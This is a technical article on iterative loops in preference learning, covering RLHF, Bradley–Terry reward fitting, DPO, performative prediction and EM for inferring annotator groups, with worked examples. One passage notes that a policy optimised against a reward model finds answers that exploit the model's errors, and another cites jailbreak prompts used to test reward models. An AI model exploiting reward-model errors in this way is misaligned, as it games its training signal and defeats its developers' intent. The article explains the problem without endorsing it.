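# Iterative target inference and model fitting in preference learning

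## How target inference and model fitting form a loop

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, models learn from people's judgements about what is better or worse instead of from a written-out goal. Many preference learning methods run in rounds. In each round, an inference step computes a target from the current model, and a fitting step refits the model to that target. The target can be a label, a reward, a preferred output, or a guess about which group of people a judgement came from. The next inference step uses the refitted model, so the two steps form a loop. This structure alone does not guarantee that the loop will converge, or that it will converge to the right answer.

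### A chatbot and two answers

In PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, one person asks two chatbots whether they know who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this record as its running example. Comparisons like this are popular because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

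Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such choices in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores an answer to a question, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Developers then train the policy, the model that writes the answers. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a question x, and training shifts probability towards answers with high scores.

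The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint will find answers that exploit its errors. The standard remedy is a penalty on drift, which gives the objective

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model before this stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers y drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For example, if π_ref gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

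Reward model fitting and policy training form a loop because training the policy makes the reward model less reliable. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that the trained policy produces answers unlike those that people compared, so the reward model must score text outside its training data. Developers respond by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely stop after one pass, and RLHF is better understood as an ongoing process.

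### One round as two maps

Write θ for the model at the start of a round. The inference step is a map I from models to targets, and the fitting step is a map F from targets to models:

target = I(θ), new θ = F(target).

A whole round is the combined map T(θ) = F(I(θ)), and running the loop means applying T over and over.

In the chatbot case, θ is the policy. The inference step samples pairs of answers from the policy, collects people's choices between them, and fits a reward model to those choices. The reward model's scores are the targets, and the fitting step trains the policy on them. θ could instead be the reward model, with policy training counted as part of inference. The steps would still repeat in the same order, so the division between inference and fitting is partly a matter of convention. The loop's behaviour depends on T.

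A fixed point is a model that T leaves unchanged. If a loop settles anywhere it normally settles at a fixed point, but a fixed point can exist without the loop ever finding it. The smallest example has a model that is a single number x. The inference step computes the target 1 + c·x, and the fitting step sets x equal to the target:

x(next) = 1 + c·x.

The constant c measures how strongly the current model influences its own next target. For any c other than 1 there is exactly one fixed point, 1/(1 − c), and each round multiplies the distance to it by the size of c. Starting from x = 0:

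| c | Successive values of x | Fixed point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 | approaches 2 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 | alternates forever |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368, … | −5 | grows without limit |

With c = −1, each round overshoots 0.5 by exactly as much as x was off before. If the fitting step moves x only halfway to the target, x reaches 0.5 in a single round. Halving the step doesn't stop x from diverging when c = 1.2, but it does slow the divergence, because x(next) becomes 0.5 + 1.1·x.

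The well-behaved case c = 0.5 is a contraction. A map is a contraction if one round brings any two starting models closer together by at least a constant factor: the distance between T(θ) and T(θ′) is at most q times the distance between θ and θ′, with the same q below 1 for every pair. Banach's fixed-point theorem, from 1922, states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated rounds approach it from any start. (The space of models must be complete, meaning that no limit points are missing from it.)

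If there were two fixed points, a round would leave both in place, so the distance between them would stay the same. But a contraction shrinks any nonzero distance, so the two points must be the same. A fixed point exists because each move is at most q times as long as the one before it, with q < 1. The total distance left to travel is therefore finite and shrinks to zero, so the sequence converges.

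The argument fails without the constant factor. The map x + 1/x, for x of 1 or more, brings every pair of points closer together, but the factor by which it shrinks their distance approaches 1 as x grows. The map has no fixed point, and repeated rounds increase x without bound.

A contraction also does not protect against wrong targets. Suppose c is 0.5 and a systematic error in the inference step turns the 1 in the formula into a 3. The loop still converges, but to 6 instead of 2. The error of 2 added to each target becomes an error of 4 in the final model, because each round carries part of the error into the next.

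### Where the loop comes from

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave a general form and the name expectation–maximization (EM) to a procedure statisticians already used, which alternates between estimating missing information and refitting a model. They credited earlier special cases to Hartley in 1958 and to Baum and colleagues in 1970, among others. In preference learning, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes at the same time: a policy acts in a simulated world, a person compares short clips of its behaviour, and a reward model is refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. They followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014) and scaled it up to deep neural networks. Because the reward could change during policy training,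 they preferred reinforcement learning methods that tolerate such changes.

The opening example of Dempster and colleagues can be followed by hand. It has 197 animals in four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model with one unknown proportion p predicts how often each category occurs. In this model, the category of 125 is a mixture of two hidden subtypes with probabilities 1/2 and p/4. Starting from p = 0.5, the inference step uses the current p to assign 25 of the 125 animals to the subtype whose frequency depends on p. The fitting step then treats this split as observed and computes p = (25 + 34)/(25 + 34 + 18 + 20) = 59/97, or about 0.608. The next two rounds give 0.6243 and 0.6265, and the limit is 0.6268. After the first few rounds, each round leaves about 13% of the remaining error, so near the limit the loop behaves like the scalar example with c of about 0.13.

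The two procedures are similar in form, but only one collects new data between rounds. The data on the 197 animals stay the same in every round. In the loop of Christiano and colleagues, the policy produces new clips as it improves, and the person then compares those clips.

### Fixed data, self-made targets and responsive data

**Fixed data with hidden variables.** Suppose a developer has a finished set of comparisons and suspects that the annotators fall into two groups with different tastes, but no one recorded who belongs to which. In each round, the inference step computes each annotator's probability of belonging to each group, and the fitting step refits one reward model per group on the same comparisons.

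In this arrangement, neither step can undo the other's progress, a property that the other loops normally lack. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, show that both steps of EM maximise the same function, one with respect to the distribution over the hidden variables and the other with respect to the model's parameters. Dempster and colleagues had already proved the practical consequence, that the likelihood (the probability that the model gives to the observed data) never falls from one round to the next. Their theorem also holds when the fitting step improves on the current model without finding the best one, but it does not hold when that step makes the model worse on the current targets.

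For such a loop, "it converges" usually means that the likelihood has stopped rising, typically at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one may exist further away. If there are two local optima, both are fixed points of the round, so the round cannot be a contraction over the whole parameter space, because a contraction has only one fixed point. The starting model can then decide which optimum the loop reaches. Dempster and colleagues also point to ridges, where a line of different parameter values fits the observed data equally well and the algorithm stops somewhere along it.

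In self-rewarding training, a language model produces its own targets by writing several answers and grading them, then trains on the ones it graded highest. No person reviews the results between rounds. The model's grading changes along with its writing, so a higher average grade in round five than in round four may reflect better answers or more lenient grading. In general, the procedure has no fixed objective that every round improves.

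*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a contraction for a single number, the policy's condition number, which is large when the model is ill-conditioned and a single step of learning from it would almost certainly fail. Under the theorem's assumptions, this number approaches a stable value, and the influence of a poor starting model decays geometrically with each iteration. This is a useful stability result, but two policies with the same condition number could favour quite different answers, so the convergence of this number leaves open whether people would agree with the grades.

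**Data or people that respond to the model.** A bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2021) uses this example to introduce loops in which each deployed model changes the data for the next one. The fitting step is still ordinary training and finds the best model for the current data, which deployment then replaces.

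Improvement within a round therefore does not add up across rounds as it does in EM. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that the gain from retraining on the current data has to outweigh the shift caused by deploying the new model. If the data respond weakly enough to the model, and the loss function is suitably curved and smooth, a round is a contraction and Banach's theorem applies. If they respond strongly, retraining can cycle. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0, much as the scalar loop alternates for c = −1, except that this loop has no fixed point.

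When such a loop converges, it reaches a "performatively stable" model, which is one that performs best on the data its own use produces. A different model might perform even better on the data it would produce, but the stable model's data cannot show whether such a model exists.

Users' preferences can also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, the next model trains on those picks, and users' preferences drift towards what the new model produces. A fixed point must now leave both the model and the preferences unchanged. If training uses only the users' picks, every item has a fixed point at which the model produces only that item and users' preferences align with it. Mixing in enough reference data from outside the loop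 makes each round of updates to the model and preferences a contraction with one fixed point.

Repeated RLHF is a responsive loop even when people's preferences don't change, because each new policy changes which answers people compare. A project can also nest one loop inside another. For example, a developer might use EM to sort annotators into groups each time a new batch of comparisons arrives. Within a batch, the likelihood will rise with each round, as EM guarantees, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the next batch because it comes from a different policy.

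## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

Once a batch of comparisons is complete, fitting a reward model to it is an ordinary estimation problem. The usual tool is much older than machine learning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It gives each item a score r and sets

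P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap d of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

### From choices to a loss

Suppose A beats B in k of n independent comparisons. The likelihood of that record is σ(d)^k · (1 − σ(d))^(n − k), and its logarithm is

k · log σ(d) + (n − k) · log(1 − σ(d)).

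Fitting means choosing d to make this as large as possible. Machine learning practice turns the sign round, averages over comparisons and calls the result the cross-entropy loss. For prompts x, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it reads

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out.

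The slope of the log-likelihood has a simple meaning. The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d), so the terms combine to k − n·σ(d). That is the number of wins A had minus the number the current gap predicts. If A won 8 of 10 comparisons, the fit proceeds like this:

| Gap d | Predicted wins for A | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
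| 1 | 7.31 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.81 | −0.81 |

The slope is zero where σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The average loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. The loss cannot fall further because a fixed gap cannot predict which two comparisons B will win.

With many items, the same balance holds for each one. Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that, at the solution, each item's observed number of wins equals its expected number of wins, summed over all the opponents it met.

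### When a solution exists and is unique

The second derivative for one pair is −n·σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is negative for every d. When each item has its own score, d is the difference between two scores, so the sum over pairs is concave in the scores. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so the starting point cannot affect which answer the fit reaches, as it can in EM.

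Concavity does not guarantee that the best scores are unique or finite. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the data determine the scores only up to a constant. This is harmless, and statisticians usually fix the constant by making the scores sum to zero. The best score may also be infinite. If A wins all 10 comparisons, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the score difference d is 10·(1 − σ(d)), which is always positive, so increasing d always improves the fit.

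Ford (1957) showed that a finite solution, unique up to a constant, exists if and only if every way of splitting the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. Equivalently, in a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, every item can be reached from every other by following arrows. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the condition holds and all three scores are equal. Without C's win, the condition fails and the gaps between the scores grow without limit. If no item in one group was ever compared with an item in the other, any gap between the groups fits equally well.

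In practice, the failure looks like slow training. Butler and Whelan observe that when an iterative fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist. Adding a small penalty on the squared scores gives a single finite solution, but the penalty then determines how far an unbeaten item's score is above the others.

An update rule can fail to converge even when the solution is unique. Fang and colleagues describe a rule by Newman (2023) that is often much faster than Zermelo's original one. It updates strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores. If A wins 8 of 10 comparisons with B, the rule sets A's strength to 4 times B's and B's strength to a quarter of A's. Starting from 1 and 1 and updating A first, the rule gives 4 and 1, which is the right ratio, and stays there. Updating both at once gives 4 and 1/4, then 1 and 1, then 4 and 1/4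 again. The gap between the scores keeps alternating between ln 16 and 0, with the correct value, ln 4, halfway between, just as the scalar loop with c = −1 alternates around its fixed point. Fang and colleagues report that simultaneous updates can diverge when the items form two groups and nearly all comparisons are between the groups. Zermelo's rule is less sensitive to the order of updates, and Ford proved that it converges whenever the estimates exist.

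### Scores from a neural network

Reward models for chatbots cannot fit a separate, independent score to each answer, because annotators typically see each answer only once. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 answers. Since no comparison shares an answer with another, Ford's condition fails for every pair, and the fitted gap between each winner and loser would be infinite. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the N/2 comparisons available for N answers in such data with the number needed to estimate N separate scores from random pairs, which grows at least as fast as N·log N.

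The remedy is to compute all scores with one function of the prompt and the answer. A comparison about cooking then affects the scores of other answers with similar features, and the model can score answers that no one has compared. If the function is a weighted sum of fixed features, the problem remains concave in the weights.

When the reward model is a neural network, the loss is still convex in the scores, but the scores are a complicated function of the network's weights, so training can stop at different solutions from different starting points. The item-by-item balance between observed and predicted wins no longer holds, because changing one answer's score changes others. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is smooth enough and the network's loss ends up close to the global minimum.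 They call it unrealistic to assume that training reaches that minimum exactly.

When people only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant. Adding one amount to all the scores for one prompt and a different amount to all the scores for another does not change any predicted choice. A score of 3 on a legal question and 1 on a recipe therefore does not establish that the legal answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measure.

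### Fitting the policy directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps RLHF's objective, with its KL penalty of strength λ. For any reward r, the best policy under that objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for a language model. Solving for the reward instead gives

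r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ · log Z(x).

The rewards of two answers to the same prompt contain the same term in Z(x). It cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes their difference, and the cross-entropy loss becomes a loss on the policy:

loss = − average of log σ( λ · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − λ · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and A won 8 of 10 comparisons. With λ = 1, the fitted policy produces A 80% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the odds of A are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, and with λ = 0.1 they are about a million to one.

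Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy's implied rewards misjudge the pair more badly, so its size again depends on the gap between observed and predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a separate reward model.

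On a fixed dataset, DPO merges the inference and fitting steps into one optimisation, without sampling from the policy. It still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has the same weakness. If A won its only comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B goes to zero, whatever the value of λ, so the penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant by Azar and colleagues that replaces the logistic loss with a quadratic one to keep the penalty effective in such cases.

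### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators always choose A and 40% always choose B. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This describes a person who leans slightly towards A and often changes their mind, though no annotator behaves this way. Fitting the groups separately would give an infinite gap in favour of A for the first and in favour of B for the second. If each annotator contributes one anonymous choice, the dataset is indistinguishable from one in which every annotator chooses A with probability 0.6.

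Sun and colleagues state assumptions that lead to the Bradley–Terry model: every answer has one true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 40% are mistaken about the answers' true values. Policy training then amplifies the majority's preference. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, a reward gap of ln 1.5 leads the trained policy to choose A about 98% of the time.

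With more than two options, the compromise can be one that no annotator likes. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators who judged coffees by temperature, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to favor lukewarm coffee. They also trained a language model on the pooled choices of two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, and it wrote many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both, which shows that the training method could represent a split taste. The failure therefore came from treating two annotators as one. One response is to fit a mixture of annotator groups with EM.

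In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general result about "hidden context", which is anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, or even the day of the week. With hidden context, the fitted scores rank items by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to an item's average chance of beating the other items. This happens because fitting matches each item's predicted wins to its observed wins. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, an item's predicted wins rise with its score, so the item with more wins must get the higher score. In RLHF, the pairs come from a policy, so how often an answer wins also depends on which other answers that policy writes.

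The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But 80% of choices favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward is ln 4 higher for the response that omits it.

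If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and every choice would be the same as before. No algorithm given only these choices can distinguish the two situations, however many choices there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They also show that if the hidden context adds noise with the same distribution to every item, the fitted order normally matches the order of average value. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because the grant's value varies far more between users than the alternative's does.

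Average value may not always be the right criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Vote-counting also has a weakness known from elections: annotators can gain by misreporting. Someone who wants A to win can rank A's strongest rival last, even if they think it is second best.

To see the effect in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset where annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also fitted a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, and judged answers by its low end.

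| Training comparisons and model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of a score distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with the pooled single-score model, the cautious rule nearly halved failures and lowered accuracy by two points. The gain came from the caution, since the same distributional model ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when answers were compared by average score. These figures measure how reward models rank prepared answers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the scores.

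### When choices follow something other than reward

A single person can also have stable preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preference holds two times in three, the best fit, which is the unique minimum of the loss, gives all three items the same score and wrongly predicts even odds for every pair.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question the usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues also made, that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher sum of rewards. For example, one clip might show a car speeding straight towards a wall it has not yet hit, while another shows a speeding car swerving out of an imminent crash and scraping the wall. The second clip has the lower sum because of the scrape, yet most people would presumably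 prefer it.

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the total reward still obtainable from a state under the best behaviour. The car heading for the wall ends in a state with a very low V, so its regret is high.

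Knox and colleagues tested the summed-reward and regret models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The participants had first learned the rewards as sums of money. On held-out choices, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. With small training sets, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving. The size of the regret model's advantage may not carry over to other settings, because the study used one simple task and excluded participants who misunderstood it.

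The choice of model also affects what could be learned from unlimited data. If the van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1, and the best policy is then never to arrive. Under the summed-reward model, the predicted choices between clips of equal length are the same for both rewards, because the added amounts cancel. Under the regret model the predictions differ, and Knox and colleagues prove that exhaustive data would identify the correct set of optimal policies.

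For chatbots, the choice between the two models often makes no difference. Knox and colleagues show that the models coincide when both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, and each action has only one possible outcome. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but not if it continues, because an answer can leave the user in a better or worse position for the next turn.

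### Whether the order of answers is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that reward modelling does not need everything the Bradley–Terry model provides. To pick the best of several answers, a developer only needs scores that rank them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same ranking. An ordinary binary classifier can produce such scores without the Bradley–Terry assumptions. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, across six language models and two datasets, and present the classifier as a workable and more flexible alternative.

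The argument holds for picking the top answer from a list, but RLHF maximises average reward, which depends on the size of each reward as well as the order. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1, while a policy that gives the best and worst equally often averages 5. If the middle reward rises to 9, the order stays the same, but the first policy now has the higher average, 9 to 5. Doubling every reward also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, just as halving λ would. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) makes a similar case for reward models that capture the distance between answers as well as their order.

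This reply shows that sizes matter, but it doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model gets them right. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that if choices follow the model, fitting it recovers the true reward differences under ideal conditions. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that choices probably don't follow the model. The model estimates how much an improvement matters from how often people choose it, but people may agree just as often about a corrected comma as about a corrected drug dose. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two answers, so this frequency can't be observed. When annotators stated the sizes of their preferences directly, the fitted model predicted those sizes poorly.

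A reward model fitted to comparisons can even get the order wrong. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with three policies. The first scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, the second scores 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and the third scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The third has the highest average, 0.85, but the second beats it by 0.1 or 0.2 in 70% of trials and loses by 0.8 or 0.9 in the rest. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these wins and losses ranks the second policy first, and more trials only reduce the statistical uncertainty in that ranking.

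## Inferring hidden annotator groups with expectation–maximization

When annotators disagree, a single reward model fitted to all their choices may not match any annotator's preferences. If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can instead use EM to infer groups of like-minded annotators and fit a reward model to each group.

### The two steps for a mixture of Bradley–Terry models

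Suppose there are K groups. Group k has a reward model r_k and a weight w_k, which is its share of the annotators. For annotator i's j-th comparison, write d_ijk for the amount by which r_k scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a member of group k makes that choice with probability σ(d_ijk). The inference step applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that annotator i belongs to group k:

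g_ik = w_k · Π_j σ(d_ijk) / Σ_h w_h · Π_j σ(d_ijh).

The numerator is the group's share times the probability that one of its members would make all of annotator i's choices. The denominator makes the K probabilities add up to 1. Because the choice probabilities multiply, weak evidence accumulates quickly. If group one chooses A 60% of the time and group two 40%, each choice of A multiplies the odds that the annotator belongs to group one by 1.5, and each choice of B divides them by 1.5.

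The fitting step then updates both parts of the model:

w_k = average of g_ik over annotators,
r_k = the reward that maximises Σ_i g_ik · Σ_j log σ(d_ijk).

This is the usual cross-entropy fit, except that annotator i's comparisons count with weight g_ik.

The formula for g_ik ignores which prompts each annotator saw. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, justify this by assuming that prompts are independent of group, which holds when a developer assigns prompts at random. The assumption is less likely to hold when users write their own prompts, because a prompt's topic may then indicate the user's group.

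### Four annotators, two groups

Four annotators each compare the same two answers four times, and they choose answer A four, three, one and zero times. Together they choose A in 8 of 16 comparisons, so a model fitted to the pooled data has a reward gap of zero, even though none of the four annotators split their choices evenly.

Now assume two groups of equal weight that start with choice rates for A of 0.6 and 0.4. For the first annotator, the probability of group one is 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296/0.1552, or about 0.84. For the others it is 0.69, 0.31 and 0.16. These probabilities add up to 2, so group one has the equivalent of two annotators and eight comparisons. Its weighted number of choices of A is 0.84 × 4 + 0.69 × 3 + 0.31 × 1, or about 5.7, which gives a new rate of 0.72. Further rounds continue as follows:

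| Group one's rate | Probability of group one for the four annotators | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.84, 0.69, 0.31, 0.16 | −10.66 |
| 0.72 | 0.98, 0.86, 0.14, 0.02 | −9.63 |
| 0.83 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.04, 0.00 | −8.84 |
| 0.86 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | −8.76 |
| 0.87 (limit) | 1.00, 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | −8.76 |

Group two mirrors group one, so its rate falls towards 0.13 and the weights stay equal. As the rates become more extreme, the memberships become more certain, which pushes the rates further until both converge at values determined by the data. At convergence, the reward gap is about 1.9 in favour of A for one group and 1.9 in favour of B for the other. The starting point matters because both groups would have stayed at 0.5 if they had started there.

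### Why no round lowers the likelihood

Take one annotator's choices, D, and any probabilities g_k over the groups. For a model θ, which here includes all the rewards and weights, define

B(g, θ) = Σ_k g_k · log[P(D, k | θ)/g_k].

Since P(D, k | θ) = P(D | θ) · P(k | D, θ), substituting and rearranging gives

log P(D | θ) = B(g, θ) + KL(g ‖ P(k | D, θ)).

Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, derive their EM algorithm from this decomposition. A KL divergence is never negative, so B is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The proof then takes three steps:

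1. The inference step sets g to the group probabilities under the old model. The KL term becomes zero, and B(g, θ_old) equals the old log-likelihood.
2. The fitting step finds a θ_new for which B(g, θ_new) is at least B(g, θ_old). The weighted fit does this because it maximises the only part of B that depends on θ.
3. B is also a lower bound for the new model, so the new log-likelihood is at least B(g, θ_new), and therefore at least the old log-likelihood.

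Summing over annotators extends the result to the whole dataset. In the first round of the example, the fitting step raises the bound from −10.66 to −10.20. The log-likelihood rises further, to −9.63, because the old group probabilities no longer match the new rates. The 0.57 difference between the two is the new KL term.

The guarantee applies to the whole dataset, not to each annotator. Over the whole run, the probability the model assigns to the first annotator's choices rises from 0.078 to 0.286, while for the annotator who chose A three times it falls from 0.062 to 0.044.

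### Hard assignment and partial fitting

The procedure above uses soft assignment, which divides each annotator between the groups, while hard assignment puts each annotator entirely in the most probable group. In the example, hard assignment puts the first two annotators in group one and sets the rate to 7/8 (0.875), after which nothing changes. Each reward model then trains only on comparisons from its own group, which saves computation.

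With equal weights, neither step of hard assignment can lower the probability of the choices given the current assignment. There are finitely many ways to sort the annotators, so the loop stops after finitely many rounds if every fit is exact and ties leave annotators where they are. However, this probability is not the likelihood of the mixture, and maximising it exaggerates differences between groups when annotators make few choices. Suppose 100 people with no preference each compare A and B once, and 50 choose A. If the two groups' rates of choosing A start at 0.6 and 0.4, hard assignment puts everyone who chose A in one group and everyone who chose B in the other. The fitted rates become 1 and 0, so random choices produce two groups with extreme and opposite tastes. Soft assignment leaves the rates at 0.6 and 0.4. The data support any other pair of rates averaging one half equally well,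 but soft assignment doesn't move the rates further from the truth.

With neural networks, a developer rarely completes the maximisation and may take only a few gradient steps per round. The proof still holds because its second step only requires that the bound not fall. If group one's rate moves only halfway from 0.60 to 0.72 in the first round, and group two's moves by the same amount, the log-likelihood rises to −10.16 instead of −9.63. If the step overshoots and the rates reach 0.99 and 0.01, the log-likelihood drops to −12.12, below its starting value.

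Training on small random batches can overshoot in this way, or improve the fit to one batch while worsening the fit to others. A developer can check for this by computing the weighted loss on the whole dataset before and after fitting, with the group probabilities held fixed. If the loss has risen, the developer can restore the guarantee by taking a smaller step or returning to the previous weights.

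A mismatched loss is harder to spot. Gupta and Narayanan compute their probabilities with a logistic function but refit the ranking model with the hinge loss of support vector machines, which they describe as an approximation. Their fitting step therefore does not maximise the bound, and the proof no longer applies, although the procedure is still called EM.

### Finding groups when training language models

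Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with DPO in an algorithm, EM-DPO, that trains one policy π_k for each group. The inference step uses the policy's implicit reward, λ · log(π_k/π_ref), in place of r_k. The fitting step is DPO with each annotator's comparisons weighted by g_ik. If the policies share no parameters, this step splits into K separate training runs. EM-DPO outputs the K policies and each annotator's group probabilities.

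One test used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with answers by country. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training users from four countries, each of whom answered 32 questions according to their country's poll results. A simulated Mexican user, for example, supported using the army against drug traffickers with 84% probability. The table gives the average reward margin (the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one), followed by accuracy.

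| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, ordinary DPO | 0.61; 68.1% | 1.14; 73.2% | 1.19; 75.4% | 1.19; 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 0.85; 71.0% | 1.47; 71.5% | 1.56; 74.7% | 1.62; 76.7% |
| DPO with true country labels | 0.73; 70.3% | 1.30; 74.0% | 1.23; 73.8% | 1.18; 77.9% |

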